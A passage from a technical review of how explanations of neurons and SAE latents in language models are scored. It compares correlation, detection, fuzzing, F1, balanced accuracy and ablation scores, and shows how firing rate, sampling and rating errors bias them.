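| 1% | 100% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

So the results for top-and-random sampling depend heavily on how rare the concept is, while those for the full data do not. Larger samples help only partly. If false labels fell on tokens independently, a sample of 320 random tokens, as in Cunningham and colleagues' protocol, would have a 96% chance of including one at a firing rate of 1%, a 27% chance at 0.1% and a 3% chance at 0.01%.

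Real neurons show the same pattern. On the bird data, where every concept fits at least 5% of the images, top-and-random correlation detected the extra labels for 93% and 94% of units. In the other six sets, where many concepts are much rarer, it detected them for only 45% to 51% of units, about the rate expected if its score moved up or down by chance. Pearson correlation on the full data detected both kinds of damage for at least 97% of units in every set.

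In practice, an explanation that is too broad usually names a wider category, such as "animal" instead of "dog", rather than "dog or a random set of other pictures". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels test on an ImageNet classifier, replacing each class with the smallest broader category that contains it. Correlation on the full data still detected almost every change. Top-and-random correlation improved from 47% to 70%, possibly because some broader categories contain far more than twice as many images, but it still failed the test.

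The poor result for Spearman correlation matters because Bricken and colleagues used it as their main score for SAE latents, but the result may not apply to those latents. When both series contain only two values and tied values share their average rank, Spearman and Pearson correlations are identical, so Spearman should have passed the tests on ideal neurons. Its results differed from Pearson's, which suggests that the code gave tied zeros different ranks. In the experiments, most units were outputs of functions that never reach exactly zero, so their inactive inputs had no ties. An SAE latent has exact zeros, so with average ranks and rounded predictions its Spearman score would behave much more like a Pearson score.

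### The same mistake at different firing rates

The label tests check whether a damaged explanation scores lower than the correct explanation of the same unit. The disputed claim about SAE latents depends on comparing scores between different units, which usually have different firing rates. A metric can pass every label test and still score different units on different scales. Converting the simulated results for ideal neurons back to ordinary correlations shows this.

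| Firing rate | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | False-positive rate with twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.58 | 0.04 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.1% |

When the labels mark twice as many inputs as activate the unit, recall is 1 and precision is 1/2 in every row, yet the correlation ranges from 0.04 to 0.71. Correlation gives sparse units higher scores than dense ones at equal precision and recall, but lower scores at an equal false-positive rate. It is unclear which comparison is fairer. The dense unit's score of 0.04 seems deserved, since the doubled labels cover almost every input and so give almost no information about when the unit is active.

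In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation, pooled the scores across neurons, and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Pearson correlation did best, averaging 0.88 over ten settings, compared with 0.66 for top-and-random Pearson and 0.09 for Spearman.

One pair of settings comes close to varying the firing rate. For an image classifier's 1,000 class neurons, each of which matches about 0.1% of the images, Pearson and top-and-random Pearson were both almost perfect. Adding 400 units for broader categories, such as groups of animals, which match more images, reduced Pearson only to 0.94 but top-and-random Pearson to 0.44. Some of this drop must come from overlapping categories, which make it harder to tell a correct explanation from one that is slightly too broad.

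A metric could get a perfect result, ranking every correct explanation above every incorrect one, and still be biased towards sparse units. For example, it might give correct explanations 0.9 for sparse units and 0.6 for dense ones, and give all incorrect explanations less than 0.6. The sparse units would then look easier to explain.

### Rating errors and rare concepts

The label tests assume that whoever applies the explanation makes no mistakes. The human raters in the crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues did make mistakes. These errors lower the correlation most for rare concepts, which penalises sparse units.

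If an explanation is exactly right but a rater gives the wrong answer at the same rate on every input, the phi coefficient gives the resulting score, which shows how large the penalty is.

| Share of inputs that fit | 0.1% rating errors | 1% rating errors | 13% rating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

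For rare concepts, the score drops to about 0.7 once the error rate equals the share of inputs that fit the concept, because there is then about one false positive for every true positive. The last column uses the error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, where nine people rated each of 300 images for five neurons. The researchers chose the five neurons for their clear concepts, such as lizards.

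The table probably overstates how much human rating errors lower the scores, because raters are unlikely to report lizards in 13% of pictures of cars. The study did not measure how rating errors or scores vary with rarity, so the size of the penalty in practice is uncertain.

Collecting more ratings reduces label errors, but the remaining errors can still lower scores substantially for rare concepts. If nine raters make independent errors 13% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.3% of the time. For a concept that fits 0.1% of images, this error rate still produces about three false positives for every true positive, so a perfect explanation scores only 0.50.

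Oikarinen and colleagues account for the rarity of concepts by using Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, one "yes" from a rater who is wrong 13% of the time raises the probability to 6%. Two "yes" ratings raise it to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in all three cases. The version that worked best replaced the fixed prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image, and needed about a fifth as many ratings as the other methods for the same accuracy.

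The researchers then used two raters per image to score 1,000 explanations of neurons in two image classifiers. The best explanation method's average correlation on one classifier was 0.30 when SigLIP supplied the labels. With human ratings, it was 0.15 using the fixed prior and 0.24 using SigLIP's prior. The researchers suggest that label noise may explain such drops. Another possible reason is that this method also used SigLIP to choose its explanations, which could have inflated the first score.

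### SAEs trained on untrained networks

An explanation can be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions. The embeddings in the table are the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network.

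| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
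| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents for each SAE, using Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the explanations. They used fuzzing scores instead of simulation correlations. In fuzzing, which takes less compute, a language model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. They chose fuzzing because earlier work had found that its scores correlate with simulation scores.

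In the largest model, scores for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored better. Bricken and colleagues also found that their scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, so the overlap may not extend to small models or to simulation scoring.

All the SAEs kept 32 latents active on each token, so within each model size the five versions had the same average firing rate. For Pythia-70M, whose SAEs had 32,768 latents, the rate was about one token in 1,000. The control's latents were as sparse as the others, but their explanations still failed, so a low firing rate is not enough to produce a high score, at least for fuzzing.

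In the randomised networks, unlike the control, a given token always enters with the same vector, even if that vector is random. Later layers can scramble this information without destroying it, so an SAE can still learn a latent that fires on a particular token. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomised networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained network, the spread increased in later layers, which would be expected if those latents responded to more abstract properties of the text.

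A linear example shows how sparse structure can survive random weights. Suppose a few active causes $z$, such as the presence of particular words, produce a vector $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions, but the same few causes are active, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can make their outputs look sparser than their inputs. They do not establish which effect matters more in language models.

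An explanation like "the word 'however'" may be entirely correct for a latent in a random network, and its high score is then justified. But the score reflects the statistics of text, in which most words are rare, rather than anything the network computes. Some of the advantage of SAE latents over neurons could have the same cause, if an SAE turns common tokens into separate latents that are easy to describe. The experiment did not score neurons or use correlation, so it does not measure how much of the advantage this explains.

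Fuzzing scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. Larger models had more latents, but the number active per token stayed at 32, so each latent fired less often on average. In the largest model, the average was about once in 8,000 tokens. Heap and colleagues speculate that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and therefore easier to classify. Less frequent firing may have contributed to the higher scores, but model size changed at the same time.

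### How much scores depend on the evaluation

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026) found that simulation scores depend heavily on the random draw of examples, and also measured the influence of several other choices. For Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance according to the main text but 50% according to the detailed table.

| Source of variance in simulation scores | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
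|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 50% | 47% |
| Text collection | 38% | 39% |
| Model that writes the explanation | 5% | 5% |
| Wording of the explanation | 4% | 5% |
| Type of SAE | 2% | 3% |

On either figure, the draw matters far more than the type of SAE. One latent in Pythia-160M received nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, which the wording of the explanation can hardly account for.

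It is unclear, though, exactly what the study correlated. It describes simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but the prompt in its appendix calls for one number per text. If that prompt produced the results, long runs of inactive tokens did not affect the score, because a latent active on one token in a 32-token text would count as active on that text. The results would then provide little evidence about how sparse activation affects token-level correlation.

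Scoring whole texts would also help explain the noise, because it leaves few numbers to correlate. If the true correlation is 0.5, an estimate from ten texts has a standard error of about 0.25, and one from twenty texts about 0.17.

Ordinary sampling noise should mostly cancel out in an average over many latents, but the averages for the five draws differ enormously.

| Draw | Average score, Pythia-160M | Average score, Apertus-8B |
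|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

With 239 Pythia latents, each average should have a standard error of only about 0.02. The draws also rank in the same order in both models. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all latents alike. For example, the code might have picked examples from the same positions in every latent's list of top texts, but the study does not explain the pattern. Scoring more latents on the same draw would not remove this effect. A comparison of latents with neurons should therefore use several draws and treat both kinds of unit identically in each.

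Scores that don't use correlation can also be unstable. Detection, in which a language model sorts whole texts into active and inactive, had an agreement between draws of only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. Fuzzing scores changed when the explanations were merely reworded, with agreement of 0.24 and 0.27. Fuzzing scores for single latents are therefore hard to trust, though Heap and colleagues' averages over 100 latents should be less affected.

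The study's three SAEs for Apertus-8B provide a rough check on whether sparser units score higher, although the study did not score neurons. The reported share of zero activations gives the SAEs' average firing rates.

| Type of SAE | Average firing rate | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with ReLU | 6.2% | 0.64 |
| Matryoshka | 0.32% | 0.68 |
| BatchTopK | 0.24% | 0.51 |

Latents in the standard SAE fired about 26 times as often as those in the BatchTopK SAE and still scored higher on average. The two sparser SAEs had similar firing rates but very different scores, and their ranking by score reversed on Pythia-160M. These differences are smaller than those between draws, so they are weak evidence about which type of SAE is best. They do suggest that, among SAE latents, firing rate affects the score little, if at all, compared with how researchers run the evaluation.

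## Scoring only active tokens, and scoring on/off classification

A simulation score combines how well a simulator predicts when a unit fires and how well it predicts the strength of firing. The unit's firing rate changes the weight of each, which causes much of the problem with sparse units. Researchers can separate the two by correlating predicted and actual strengths on active tokens alone, or by ignoring strength and treating the explanation as a classifier of active and inactive text.

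### Correlation over active tokens

The active-token score is the Pearson correlation computed only over the set $A$ of tokens on which the unit is active,

$$r_A = \frac{\sum_{t\in A} (a_t - \bar a_A)(s_t - \bar s_A)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in A} (a_t - \bar a_A)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t\in A} (s_t - \bar s_A)^2}},$$

where the bars are averages over $A$.

Scoring only active tokens does not seem to have an established protocol, though some published methods come close. Paulo and colleagues say researchers traditionally run simulation scoring only on activating examples, although they also call top-and-random sampling the standard. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had their simulator predict activations on sequences that activate the latent. But these examples are whole passages, so the inactive tokens around each activation still count toward the score. If a latent fires once in a 32-token passage, 97% of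 the scored values are zeros.

Scoring only active tokens removes the firing rate from the correlation formula. Over all tokens, a perfect on/off prediction usually has a higher correlation for a sparse unit than for a dense one. Over active tokens, that prediction is constant, so it doesn't raise the score of either unit. Scoring only active tokens also excludes the false positives that pull a rare unit's score towards zero on ordinary text.

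That second change is a serious loss, as the "stop" example from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* shows. In that example, an explanation that covered every "stop" got a high simulation score, although the latent fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". In EleutherAI's version, the explanation "the word 'stop'" and the correct explanation lead to the same predictions on every active token, so their active-token scores are equal. The score ignores the broad explanation's false positives, and a simulator could predict 10 on every inactive token without lowering it.

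The price example shows another problem. The latent's three activations were 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "\$".

| Explanation | Correlation over all 14 tokens | Correlation over the 3 active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "dollar sign" | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| "currency symbols" | 0.98 | undefined |
| "prices" | 0.21 | undefined |

"Currency symbols" is right about every token, but it gives the same prediction for all three active ones, so the correlation is undefined. If undefined results count as zero, the best explanation scores the same as "prices" and lower than "dollar sign", which misses two of the three activations. This would happen often, because most explanations describe what a unit responds to but not how strongly. Unrounded predictions would rarely be exactly constant, but then the score would depend on tiny differences in the simulator's confidence.

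Restricting the tokens also narrows the range of values, and correlations tend to be lower over a narrow range. Suppose the predictions on active tokens equal the real activations plus an independent error with standard deviation $e$. If the active values have standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

$$r_A = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + e^2}}.$$

With $e = 1$, a unit with $\sigma = 2$ scores 0.89 and one with $\sigma = 0.5$ scores 0.45, even though the predictions are equally accurate. So the score is lowest for units whose activation strengths hardly vary, which an on/off explanation describes best. The score is always undefined for the binary latents that Quirke and colleagues trained, because their values are only 0 or 1 and so don't vary across active tokens.

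Thresholding a neuron to match a latent's firing rate can also narrow the range of its active values. Suppose a direction's values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting only the negative values to zero leaves active values with a standard deviation of 0.60. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations above the mean, while leaving the remaining values unchanged, reduces that to 0.34. With $e = 0.5$, the active-token score falls from 0.77 to 0.56.

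Sparse units also provide few active tokens to score. The standard error of a correlation $\rho$ estimated from $n$ independent pairs is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$, so estimating a correlation of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 226 active tokens. Finding that many in randomly chosen text takes about 500 tokens for a unit that fires on 46% of them and 226,000 for one that fires on 0.1%. Researchers can instead look up active tokens directly. This doesn't bias the active-token score as long as weak and strong activations keep their natural proportions, but taking only the strongest examples would distort the range again. Activations in the same passage also tend to be similar, so 226 tokens from a few passages give a less precise estimate than 226 from separate ones.

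### A two-part score

The active-token score is more useful when paired with an on/off measure over all the text. This pairing matches the two-component statistical models that Paulo and colleagues cite for data with many zeros. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also pairs its on/off measures with one that uses simulated strengths and takes more compute.

F1 and AUPRC are reasonable choices for the on/off half, since both passed the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

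$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In the price example, it is 0.50 for "dollar sign", 1.00 for "currency symbols" and 0.40 for "prices". AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is traced by lowering the threshold for counting a prediction as positive, so it does not require choosing a single threshold for the predictions.

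Units A and B illustrate what the two scores add. They have the same activations on 1,000 tokens, but their explanations lead to different predictions.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Other 993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation, both units | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for unit A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for unit B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

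| Unit | Ordinary Pearson score | F1 | Active-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The explanation of unit A predicts exactly when the unit fires but is useless for predicting how strongly. The explanation of unit B is exactly right about strength, but three of its seven positive predictions are false. A researcher who saw only the Pearson scores would think the explanations equally good and could not tell what was wrong with either.

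The Pearson score can itself be split along these lines. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the part of a simulation score that comes from predicting each passage's average from the part that comes from predicting variation within passages. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data, a predictor given nothing but each passage's true average would score 0.288, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. The same algebra works with active and inactive tokens in place of passages. If the average prediction is higher on active tokens than on inactive ones,

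$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta + \sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}\;r_w.$$

$\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from the difference between active and inactive tokens, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The last factor, $r_w$, is the correlation that remains after subtracting each group's average from its values. A perfect on/off prediction scores $\eta$. The two terms are 0.80 and 0 for unit A, and 0.64 and 0.16 for unit B.

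F1 also depends on firing rate, but it favours dense units. If a unit fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, an explanation that predicts firing on every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.63 for a unit that fires on 46% of tokens, 0.21 at 12% and 0.002 at 0.1%. The chance level of AUPRC is $p$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports this effect in an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and 512 active at a time, where many latents fired so densely that their token patterns were trivial to explain. A comparison of latents with neurons should therefore give the score of the "every token" explanation beside each F1.

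Another difficulty is choosing the cut-off above which a unit counts as active. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE latent, but any choice is somewhat arbitrary for a neuron. In the ranking test by Oikarinen and colleagues, AUPRC averaged 0.84 and F1 0.81, both below Pearson correlation. They suspect that turning activations into zeros and ones loses useful information and that no single cut-off suits every neuron.

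F1 also has to reflect how often false positives naturally occur, and measuring that takes a lot of text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reduces the compute needed by using Neuron to Graph, which replaces English explanations with token patterns that can be checked without a language model. For each of up to 16 activating sequences, the method finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at at least half its original strength, then tests which tokens in that ending it can replace with wildcards. One latent's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right when they matched but missed almost half the activations. Token patterns can also express much less than English can.

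The importance of predicting a unit's activation strength, and not just whether it is active, depends on whether the network uses that strength. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tests this by inserting a step function at every node of the model, which limits each node to two values, and measuring how much the task loss rises. If the loss hardly changes, an on/off explanation leaves out little of importance. Among models of the same total size, the loss generally rose less in those with more nonzero weights. The nodes were parts of specially trained transformers, not SAE latents, so the result does not show how much strength matters for latents.

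### Detection and fuzzing

Detection and fuzzing leave strength out altogether. In detection the scoring model judges whole passages, and in fuzzing it judges marked tokens.

EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing in 2024. For detection, its researchers divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength, took five passages from each group and added 20 random passages in which the latent was inactive. The scorer saw five passages at a time in random order. For fuzzing, they took seven activating passages from each group. They marked the active tokens in five of them and inactive tokens in the other two, giving 50 correct and 20 incorrect examples. Each incorrect example had the average number of marks across all the examples.

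Because a scorer that always answers "yes" would be right on 50 of the 70 examples, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative ones. With $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{R + (1 - F)}{2}.$$

The scorer that always outputs "yes" then gets 0.5. In a later experiment by Paulo and colleagues, random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. The latents' own explanations had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

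Sample proportions have varied since. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) explains units that capture how a reasoning model differs from the model it came from, and uses only ten passages per unit.

| Work | Positive examples | Negative examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 50 | 20 | Balanced accuracy |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | Accuracy |
| Quirke and colleagues | 50 | 50 | F1 |
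| *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* | 5 | 5 | Accuracy |

The main attraction of on/off classification is its lower cost. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that scoring a million latents on five examples each with GPT-4o mini would cost \$125 by detection or fuzzing and \$4,700 by simulation.

The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a moderate Pearson correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, equivalent to 37% of the variance. On 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing and 0.46 with detection. They consider fuzzing the closest substitute for simulation because both mostly test which tokens are active. But they computed all these scores on the same mix of 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples, so the scores may agree partly because they share the weakness of using a sample where active text is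 far more common than in reality.

Scoring methods can disagree about the same explanation. One latent in their study fires on parts of web addresses. Its explanation, which mentions links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, whereas the simulator had to predict which pieces of a link activate the latent. Another latent fires on words such as "is" in certain sentences. Its vague explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain such verbs without activating the latent.

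Fuzzing also has a weakness in how the marks are placed. EleutherAI found that its scorers were very bad at spotting wrongly marked examples. Chen examined later fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. These runs put the wrong marks on text where the latent is inactive. The activating passages were 17 tokens long and usually had the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the text or the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models.

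Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. If the wrong marks had been in random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880. A rule that only counts marks, regardless of position, scored 0.969 because every negative example had the same number of marks and the positive ones varied. There is little sign that the language models used the middle-token cue, since they rarely followed it in the few examples (16 for each scorer) where it pointed to the wrong answer. Still, a score of 0.84 is hard to read as evidence about an explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation scores higher. Chen proves that such rules would score exactly 0.5 if the marks in positive and negative examples followed the same distribution, but did not build such a test set.

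*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that detection was the most stable of the four scores it compared. When a different language model wrote the explanations, agreement between the detection scores was 0.75 for Pythia-160M and 0.85 for Apertus-8B. For simulation it was 0.57 and 0.44, and for fuzzing 0.30 and 0.13. However, a detection score can be stable and still be biased toward overstating how precise an explanation is.

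### High balanced accuracy with low precision

Balanced accuracy gives the positive and negative classes equal weight. An explanation with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1% therefore has a balanced accuracy of $(0.9 + 0.99)/2 = 0.945$, however rarely the unit activates.

| Share of natural examples that are positive | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.945 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
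| 10% | 0.945 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.945 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.945 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 0.945 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When 0.1% of examples are active, about 92% of the positive predictions are wrong, yet balanced accuracy is still 0.945. This is why balanced accuracy failed the Extra Labels test. If an explanation fits twice as many examples as it should, its false-positive rate is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples that are active. At $p = 0.001$, that lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

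For detection, the relevant rate is the share of passages with at least one activation, which is usually higher than the firing rate per token. If a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens and its activations are independent, it appears in 3.2% of 32-token passages, and the precision would be 75%. If it fires on every token of the passages where it appears, it appears in only 0.1% of passages, and the precision would be 8%. Most latents probably fall somewhere in between.

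Changing the metric does not help if the sample stays the same. Quirke and colleagues chose F1 because latents are inactive much more often than they are active, which makes accuracy misleading. But they computed it on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. On a balanced sample like this, the explanation in the table has an F1 of 0.942, almost the same as its accuracy. F1 reveals low precision only if the sample, or the weights applied to it, reflect how rarely the unit activates.

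The figures can in principle be corrected afterwards, because recall, the false-positive rate and the firing rate together determine precision, but in practice the false-positive rate is too uncertain. If a scorer makes no false positives on 100 negative examples, the true rate could still be about 3%. For a unit present in 0.1% of examples, precision could then be anywhere from 3% to 100%. To be reasonably sure that precision exceeds 50%, a researcher would need about 3,300 negative examples with no false positives.

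Detection needs passages in which the unit never fires, and these are rare for dense units. If activations were independent across tokens, a neuron active on 46% of tokens would be silent throughout about three in a billion 32-token passages, while a latent active on 12% of tokens would be silent throughout 1.7% of them. Researchers can therefore hardly use detection on an ordinary neuron unless they raise the threshold for activity, and the comparison with latents then depends on that threshold.

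### Near misses as negative examples

A few dozen well-chosen negatives can expose a bad explanation of a rare latent, although even a few hundred random ones cannot establish an explanation's precision. Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random negatives are very diverse and unlikely to contain the token that a latent responds to. Negatives without that token cannot show whether the latent fires on it everywhere or only in one context.

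In one of their cases, a latent responds to buffers in various senses, and also to "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation written from examples of all activation strengths mentioned all of these and scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. A narrower one, written from the strongest examples, covered only things that separate or protect, and scored 0.80 and 0.74. The broad explanation may well be better, since the latent does fire on the other words. But random text rarely contains any of them, so its scores would hardly have fallen even if it had been much too broad.

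EleutherAI looked for harder negatives in text that activates similar latents. When an SAE latent is active, it adds its decoder direction to the reconstructed activations. Latents with similar decoder directions often respond to related text, especially in large SAEs, where several specialised latents may replace one general latent from a smaller SAE. Text that activates a neighbouring latent is therefore a likely near miss. It might also activate the original latent, and EleutherAI says its early version did not fully deal with this.

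The "stop" latent shows how much the choice of negatives matters. Suppose half of its activations follow "don't" and half follow "won't", and the near misses are passages with "stop" in other contexts. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each explanation, assuming the scorer applies it without error.

| Negative examples | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages without "stop" | 1.00 | 0.75 |
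| Half random, half near misses | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Near misses only | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The broad explanation can score higher, the same or lower, depending entirely on the negatives. A score on near misses is therefore useful for finding overly broad explanations of a given unit, but its absolute value means little unless the examples are reweighted to their natural frequencies. Comparisons between dictionaries may also be unfair, because a latent in a large SAE probably has closer neighbours than a neuron or a latent in a small SAE, and so would face harder negatives.

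Even good negatives can miss errors inside activating passages. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary latent for words about searching. Its explanation had perfect detection and fuzzing scores, but some activating passages contained further instances of "search" on which the latent did not fire. The researchers partly blame the random negatives and suggest choosing ones with similar meaning. But detection treats an activating passage as a positive example, so "yes" is the correct answer even if the latent did not fire on every instance. Fuzzing would catch the error only if the incorrect marks happened to fall on the instances where the latent did not fire. A token-by-token simulation score would count each of these as a false positive if the simulator followed the explanation.

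### Weighting units by firing rate

All these scores apply to one unit at a time, and researchers usually average them over a dictionary with equal weight for each latent. That lets an SAE get a high average by packing activity that is hard to explain into a few latents that fire all the time. Quirke and colleagues therefore also report averages weighted by firing rate. With $p_i$ for the firing rate of latent $i$ and $S_i$ for its score, such an average is

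$$\bar S = \frac{\sum_i p_i S_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The ordinary average is the expected score of a randomly chosen latent, and the weighted average is the expected score of the latent behind a randomly chosen activation. Suppose 999 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 60% of tokens and scores 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.75.

Weighting the latents often reversed one of Quirke and colleagues' main comparisons. On SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat ordinary ones on unweighted fuzzing scores in every layer tested, but often scored lower on weighted scores. The binary transcoders had more latents with extremely high firing rates, including one active on over half of all tokens, and these latents tended to score low. Quirke and colleagues suggest that these latents encode information that ordinary latents encode in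 weak activations.

A single training run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B did not show the reversal.

| F1 on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Weighting lowered three of the four averages and left the other unchanged, which suggests that frequent latents tend to be harder to explain even when the score involves no correlation. Weighting does not correct the scores of individual latents, so a rare latent with a precision of 8% keeps its inflated score but counts for less in the average. Weighted averages can also depend heavily on a few dense latents, for which inactive passages are hardest to find.

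Whether the weights are appropriate depends on whether activations of well-explained and badly explained latents matter equally to the model. Quirke and colleagues tested this in one layer of SmolLM2-135M. They sorted a binary transcoder's latents by fuzzing score into groups with about the same total number of activations, then switched off one group at a time. All but two groups, both with very high scores, had nearly the same effect on the model's loss.

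## Putting the predicted activations back into the model

A unit's activations can be easy to predict even if the model makes little use of them. A more direct test is to replace the real activations with the predicted ones while the model runs and measure how much its next-token predictions change. The effect of a missed activation then depends on how much the model relied on it, not on its share of the unit's variance. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* calls such interventions critical for distinguishing information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses.

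### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues called their version ablation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities at each position of text $x$. In the numerator, the simulator's predictions $s(x)$ replace the activations of neuron $n$, and in the denominator the neuron's average activation $\mu$ replaces them. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over positions, and the divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A score of 1 means the predictions leave the output unchanged. A score of 0 means they change the output as much as the constant $\mu$ does, and a negative score means they change it more.

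Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score, according to Atkinson and Feucht. A rough calculation suggests when it should be. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in activation. If $g_t$ is the output's sensitivity to the neuron on token $t$, and interactions between tokens are ignored,

$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \frac{\sum_t g_t\,(a_t - s_t)^2}{\sum_t g_t\,(a_t - \mu)^2}.$$

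If the sensitivity is the same everywhere and the predictions have the best possible scale and offset, the ablation score equals $r^2$. When sensitivity varies, correlation and the ablation score can rank explanations differently. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, always with a strength of 1, and the output is 100 times as sensitive to it on ten of those tokens as on any other. An explanation that covers only the other 90 has a correlation of 0.95 and an ablation score of 0.08, while one that covers only the ten has a correlation of 0.32 and an ablation score of 0.92.

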